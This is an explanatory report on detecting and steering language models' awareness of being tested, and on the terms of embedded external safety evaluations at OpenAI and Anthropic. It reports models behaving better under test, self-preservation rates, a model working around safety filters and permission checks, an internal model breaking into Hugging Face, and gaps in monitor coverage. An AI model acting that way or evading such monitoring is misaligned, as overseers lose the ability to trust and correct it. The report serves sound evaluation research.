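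v = average of (activation on test prompt − activation on matching real-use prompt)

Suppose there are only two pairs and each activation has only two numbers. If the differences are (2, 5) and (4, 3), their average is (3, 4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To score a new prompt, the researcher multiplies its activation by this direction, number by number, and adds the results. An activation of (5, 5) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, and one of (2, 1) scores 2, so the first prompt looks more like a test. (Heidari and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, which only reverses the sign.)

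Steering uses the same direction to change the model:

new activation = old activation − c × direction

With c = 5, the activation (5, 5) becomes (2, 1), and the rest of the model computes its answer from a value that looks like real use. If c is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces nonsense. Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints during tests. They then used such a vector to get it to write code as it would in real use.

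| Method | What the tester must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test | Send one more message |
| Comparing answers to matched prompts, with and without signs of a test | Send queries |
| Counting remarks about tests | Read the raw chain of thought |
| Editing the reasoning | Change the chain of thought and let the model continue |
| Monitoring logits | Read the scores of possible next tokens |
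| Using a probe or verbalizer | Read activations |
| Steering | Change activations while the model runs |

The developer can keep the weight file in every case, but the methods differ widely in how much they expose. Charnock and colleagues place chain of thought at the lowest level of access in their scheme and full activations at the highest.

### What a probe may be detecting

A probe might respond to prompts that merely look like tests, even if the model has not inferred that it is being tested. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, checked for some simple versions of this problem in Llama 3.3 70B. Their probe scored 0.816 at separating test prompts from real ones, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Prompt length alone scored 0.584 and the number of special characters alone scored 0.598, so the probe was detecting more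 than formatting.

But a probe trained only on the difference between "yes" and "no" answers, with no context, reached 0.682. The main probe also mistook real users' maths questions for tests when they resembled benchmark problems. A student's homework may look like a benchmark to the model as well, but an auditor cannot tell from this whether the model would answer the student differently.

Heidari and colleagues found similarly mixed results. In all six models, the probe at the best layer scored above 0.7. But the correlation between its reading on a prompt and whether the model mentioned a test never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction did as well. Steering four of the models with the probe's direction did increase their remarks about tests, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction is evidently related to awareness, even though its reading on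 a single prompt is nearly useless.

Anthropic also found its probe for Mythos Preview noisy and only weakly related to the verbalizer's results. For Mythos 5, it compared a probe, a verbalizer and the model's answer when asked afterwards how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios, but they agreed only weakly with one another. Anthropic could not say whether they measure different kinds of awareness or are just unreliable.

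### What steering may change besides awareness

Anthropic also steered an early version of Mythos Preview with three vectors, built from prompts about recognising a test, about monitoring and about behaving differently under observation. Suppressing them reduced the model's remarks about tests and moderately increased its misbehaviour. To check whether any disturbance would have done the same, Anthropic steered with vectors built from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Their effects were smaller or not statistically significant.

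The largest increase was in helping people with misuse. Effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited, and even with steering, no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Apollo's argument is mostly about deception and loss of control, so this experiment supports it less than the overall increase suggests.

The later experiment on Mythos 5 provides even weaker evidence. Anthropic used a tenth of the earlier steering strength on 200 scenarios, chosen because they often led the model to mention tests. Only the vector for behaving differently under observation clearly reduced those remarks and increased misbehaviour. The irrelevant vectors now had comparable or smaller effects on misbehaviour, so some of the increase may have come simply from disturbing the model. They did not consistently increase or reduce remarks about tests, which is some evidence that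 the real vector did suppress awareness.

Anthropic warns that the vector contrasting a test with a conversation may also make the model friendlier and more conversational. A friendlier model might agree to a harmful request even if its awareness of being tested has not changed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with features for sycophancy increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features for scheming. A vector that suppresses awareness may therefore also affect how eager the model is to please.

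Steering a model to suppress test awareness sometimes has no effect because the model had little awareness to suppress. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used Hua and colleagues' method on a Nemotron model with a measured self-preservation rate of 56.7%. Suppressing awareness left the rate almost unchanged, but only 0.8% of the model's answers had contained words about tests before steering. Steering towards awareness raised that share to 5.2% and cut the self-preservation rate to 39.9%. So test awareness could have hidden some of this model's self-preservation, but it apparently had not done so in the original measurement.

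An auditor who always suppresses a model's awareness of being tested could miss a different danger, which is that the model may mistake a real system for a fake one and damage it. Steering the model to treat everything as real would hide that mistake. Anthropic now tests for it directly.

### Making the test harder to recognise

Auditors could instead improve the test and leave the model unchanged. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that in open models, awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions to reflect on its own thinking, which anyone who controls the system prompt can do, eliminated the model's awareness, even in capable models.

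Anthropic built some of its Mythos 5 audits from real Claude Code sessions, either by continuing a session or by reconstructing one from its content. These audits produced weaker signs of test recognition than invented scenarios did. The probe scored them about the same as real sessions, but the verbalizer and the follow-up question still gave markedly higher readings for the audits than for real sessions.

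This result is evidence both for and against the need for internal access. Looking inside the model helps an auditor judge whether a test is realistic, and an auditor who had only the probe would have been falsely reassured. But the follow-up question, which needs no internal access, also exposed the problem. The answers may exaggerate it, since a model that reasons at length about whether it was in a test can develop a suspicion it did not have before.

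Some tests will always look odd. In one of Anthropic's most suspicious scenarios, a purchasing assistant is asked to buy weapons-grade nuclear material. If a model would be just as suspicious of a real request like this, its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide to how it would behave in real use. Anthropic cannot check whether it would be as suspicious, because it has no reliable source of real conversations with comparable stakes.

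Evaluators who have permission to read records of real use can avoid the problem of artificial tests. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching other agents with those checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, so a reviewer would have to read more than 10,000 responses on average to find one. Before release, a model also has few users to observe, and logs cannot show what it would do in a situation that has not yet come up.

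Matched prompts seem the best starting point for an auditor without internal access. In Montoya and colleagues' study, the code that models wrote revealed the difference in their behaviour, regardless of what their reasoning contained. The same comparison could expose a commercial model that behaves better under test, provided that the auditor can write at least some prompts the model treats as real use. If the model treats every prompt as a test, its answers will look alike and the comparison will find nothing. Activations can add the most in that case, but it is also where the current disagreement between probes and verbalizers is the most serious problem.

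### Steerable endpoints and equal access

A steerable endpoint could return only text, without showing the auditor any activations. The developer should offer several vectors, including irrelevant ones, and let the auditor set the strength, rather than provide only an on-off switch. After the Mythos 5 result, an auditor who saw misbehaviour increase would need to know whether an irrelevant vector had the same effect and whether the increase persisted at other strengths. Auditors who wanted to build their own vectors, so that they didn't have to trust the developer's choice of prompts, would also need activations.

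Equal access is the easiest of Apollo's demands to defend. When Anthropic reports that suppressing test awareness has only modest effects, it is using a tool it already has to support a claim about its own product. Letting an outsider repeat the experiment would take much less work than inventing the method did. However, the rule gives developers a reason not to try steering, because those that never try it would not have to offer it to anyone. Apollo's minimum list partly guards against this, since it would entitle evaluators to the raw chain of thought and activations whether or not the developer had used them.

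## What weights leave out and who sets the terms of access

An auditor with all the access discussed so far, from the weights to a steerable endpoint, could run any test on a finished model. They still couldn't tell whether the model had been trained on the test questions, whether an earlier version had attacked a real system, or whether anyone at the company reads the alerts from its monitoring software.

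The weights are the result of training and preserve little of how it went. Testers can sometimes make a model recite text it has memorised, which shows that the text was in the training data. But a text may have been in the data even if testers can't get the model to recite it.

Knowing what was in the training data can change the meaning of a test result. Suppose a model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests, and 90 of the 100 were in its training data along with the refusals the developer wanted. If both failures were among the ten requests that were not in the training data, the failure rate on those ten is 20%, compared with 2% overall. An auditor with the training data can find exact overlaps with a text search, while one with only the weights might never suspect them.

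To fill this gap, Casper and colleagues asked in 2024 for outside-the-box access to a developer's records, in addition to white-box access to the model. They argue that the records let auditors examine how a company built its model and aim their tests at likely weak points.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside teams had the infrastructure to repeat this, so OpenAI instead spent several weeks taking assessors through its methods and results. Their feedback changed the final procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The assessors probably learned more about this risk from OpenAI's records than they would have from a few weeks alone with the weights, but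 they had to rely on what OpenAI showed them.

An auditor can check a claim about a model by running it, but needs the company's records to check a claim about what happened during training. A summary prepared for auditors may leave out an important event.

### The argument for working inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) starts from incidents such as OpenAI's internal models breaking into Hugging Face. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. The Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development, so Apollo argues that no test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, and that models' ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from outside testing.

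The timing of the incident is a good reason to give outsiders earlier access, but not necessarily to have them work on site. A developer could let them query versions of the model saved during training, which Charnock and colleagues include even in their lowest access level. But querying a model won't show them what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence to keep developing advanced AI safely. They concern *subversion*, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors. The table adds the evidence each claim would need.

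| Developer's claim | Evidence needed | Would the weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training tasks, records of what earned rewards, earlier versions | No |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards | Mostly |
| No model attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of internal use, flagged behaviour, incident records | No |
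| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The monitors, raw chains of thought, planted test cases | Partly |

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six narrower claims about the monitoring of models that a company uses internally. One is that monitors run everywhere the company uses its models, and another is that they would detect a model that went rogue.

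Suppose a company's monitors cover 90% of its internal use of a model and catch 95% of the rogue actions that occur there. If rogue actions are equally common everywhere, the company catches 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of them. If half of them occur in the unmonitored 10%, it catches only 47.5%. An auditor who had the weights of both the model and the monitor could estimate the 95% in tests. The 90% depends on how the company has set up its systems, so an auditor has to inspect those systems to find it.

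### What the four groups agreed with OpenAI

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on November 16, 2026. The assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behaviour. The table draws on announcements by Apollo Research and OpenAI, on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on statements Mowshowitz quotes. Dashes mark missing terms.

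| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks? | What can models' internals reveal that helps with monitoring, debugging and alignment during training? |
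| Materials | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, records of training interventions, monitoring systems, some researchers | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, many past transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
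| Place | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI | Inside OpenAI |
| Funding | – | – | No payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | – |
| Publication | Two public reports, subject to redaction | – | A public report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings as work proceeds; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards for good results. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.)

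None of the four is assessing OpenAI's safety as a whole. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. That is a sensible place to look, since misbehaviour may start in training, but finding no problems there would be little evidence about OpenAI's other runs. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors again.

Transluce will study OpenAI's tests more than its models. If an OpenAI test for deception misses obvious lies, Transluce could find this by comparing the test's scores with the transcripts behind them, but nobody could learn it from the weights.

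### Redaction, attestation and disputes

Under OpenAI's 2025 terms, outside testers needed its written approval to publish, and it reviewed their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. According to the contract excerpts OpenAI published, confidential information included the terms themselves and any results from models it had not released by the proposed publication date. A tester who thought the terms had distorted a result could therefore have had trouble explaining why.

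The new agreements are better on this point. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact "intellectual property and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded team learns. Transluce may disclose that redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed.

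Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for information from conversations with staff. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (an *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish that based only on the engineer's statement.

1. Apollo can ask OpenAI to attest that this happened, and publish the fact if it does.
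2. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring logs and publish what it finds there.
3. If Apollo has no access to those logs, it can report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, such as an engineer misremembering which monitor was off. But it also makes access to logs more important, because without them the company can keep a true statement out of the report. Readers would know that something was missing, but might not know that it concerned a monitor.

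If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the usual route fails. The committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

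That matters most for the internal-only model in Transluce's pilot. Transluce cannot publish any results about it, however serious, so the public will learn only about released models. The committee may still act on what it reads, but the public could not tell if the committee ignored a warning.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay prevents harm when the problem is a working attack on a safeguard. It makes less sense for a finding that last year's training records were incomplete, because nobody can exploit it.

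### "Employee-like" access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic had already made a similar pledge after details of the Hugging Face attack became public. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-like access.

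Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx also objected that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages.

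OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "employee". A new engineer at a large company may see very little of another team's work, so "employee-like" access is a vague standard. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a clearer one. It asks companies to give evaluators the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.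 It also asks for candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

The pilot falls short of that standard. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI decides whether to grant each request for more access and must approve each staff member Transluce sends. Some of this is reasonable, since employers screen new employees for security risks and conflicts of interest. A six-week pilot is also a fair way to find problems before opening more systems. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

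Mowshowitz argues that people should welcome the pilot, because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but recognise that it does not keep Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling separate commitments, known as the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were disputing even the narrower terms. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, who wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the *initial* access and objected to Apollo trying to influence a decision while talks continued. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards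 for a credible embedded evaluation.

Chen's reply leaves open whether Apollo will get more access later. But OpenAI's announcement had promised access to several models, monitoring systems and flagged behaviours in the first stage alone. If Meinke's description is accurate and the scope doesn't change, Apollo could examine only part of the claim about training, and only for one model. It would have almost no evidence for assessing the claim that no model attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale similarly wrote in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's remit.

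Permission to talk to staff also helps little if staff are afraid to talk. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that their dismissal from OpenAI's safety teams, and how the company handled it, frightened former colleagues and weakened cooperation with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. Their letter gives one side of a dispute over the dismissals. Evaluators could test its claim by asking staff whether they feel free to disagree, provided OpenAI doesn't choose everyone they ask.

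### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" in October. On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, based partly on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. Even complete access to one model's weights would not have allowed METR to estimate how quickly a series of models was improving or why.

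Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since rivals would want details of how a company speeds up its research. But readers cannot check METR's reasoning against the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. If Anthropic had wanted to use redaction to protect its reputation, this was an obvious finding to remove. Its inclusion makes the published conclusions more credible, but another expert who saw the redacted evidence might still reach a different estimate.

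METR had worked under a similar constraint earlier in the year. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a new model was about to come out.

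### When access becomes evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of outside evaluations useful now that companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. A company can truthfully announce that six evaluators spent four months in its offices, but readers can't tell from this whether its models are safe. To judge that, they need to know what the evaluators looked for, what they could have found and whether they could have published it.

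A simple calculation shows how much the last two matter. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a company's models have a serious flaw, and that evaluators with good access would find such a flaw 70% of the time. Let q be the chance that the published report looks clean even though the flaw exists. If evaluators never report a flaw that isn't there, then after a clean report the chance of a flaw is

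0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8)

| Conditions | q | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Good access, and the evaluators publish everything | 0.30 | 7% |
| The company secretly removes half of the bad findings | 0.65 | 14% |
| The company secretly removes every bad finding | 1.00 | 20% |
| The evaluators publish everything but see only one of ten places where the flaw might be | 0.93 | 19% |

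If the company can secretly remove every bad finding, readers learn nothing from a clean report. Giving evaluators the right to disclose that redactions changed a conclusion fixes much of this, because the report then no longer looks clean. The disclosure doesn't prove that a flaw exists, though, since the company may have removed a legitimate trade secret.

In this example, narrow access is nearly as damaging as secret censorship, even when everyone is honest, so the dispute over Apollo's scope matters more than how many people it sends or how long they stay. A narrow assessment can still be useful if its conclusion is equally narrow. METR could reasonably report that it found little misbehaviour in one training run, but OpenAI could not cite that as evidence about its models in general.

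How samples are selected from the available material also affects what an evaluator can conclude. If Transluce drew 30,000 past transcripts at random and found no deception, the earlier formula would put the rate of detectable deception in that pool below about one in 10,000. If OpenAI picked the transcripts, finding no deception would support no such bound, however many there were. An evaluator should therefore state who chose the sample and how.

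Payment is harder to assess. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, never contingent on their results, and that some declined it. A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient. Signatories of the Forum's letter want companies to avoid evaluators with which they have other significant business, and want funding to continue after an unflattering report.

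Refusing payment does not remove every incentive either. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot, but it needs the company's agreement for the broader assessment in 2027. An evaluator specialising in work inside AI companies could suffer more from losing access than from losing one fee. Publishing the record of refused requests helps, because a company that shut out a critical evaluator would at least have to do so publicly.

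Goodfire's position is more awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but it is unusual for an independent assessor to work for a company that might later buy it. This matters little if Goodfire's main job is to help OpenAI's researchers find faults, but it would matter a lot if OpenAI used Goodfire's findings to reassure the public.

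Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and publish the results. This makes it harder for a developer to present the access it granted as evidence that its claims are true. If OpenAI claims that its monitors cover all internal use, for example, and Apollo can inspect only one team's systems, readers can see that the evidence covers only part of the claim. Apollo also warns that the evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

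### What the law requires

Voluntary agreements let a company refuse a request or end the arrangement. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, describes one way to comply.

Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams should have adequate access to the model, which may extend to its internals, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They should also have relevant information about the model and enough time (the Code's example is 20 business days). The wording ties access to what a test needs, so a developer can argue that a particular test does not need gradients.

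Appendix 3.5 calls for signatories to use qualified independent evaluators in addition to their own teams. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, they must take the extra uncertainty into account. These provisions cover tests of a model, so they don't entitle an outsider to spend four months examining how a company responds to alerts.

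The Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. These experts would not depend on the developer's goodwill, but they would work for a regulator and might not be free to publish.

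California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and when they release a new model, they must report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to give evaluators any particular access. It protects certain employees, but not outside evaluators, who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people within the company. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

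The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from members of Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It is one of three major federal proposals on advanced AI, none of which had become law by December 4.
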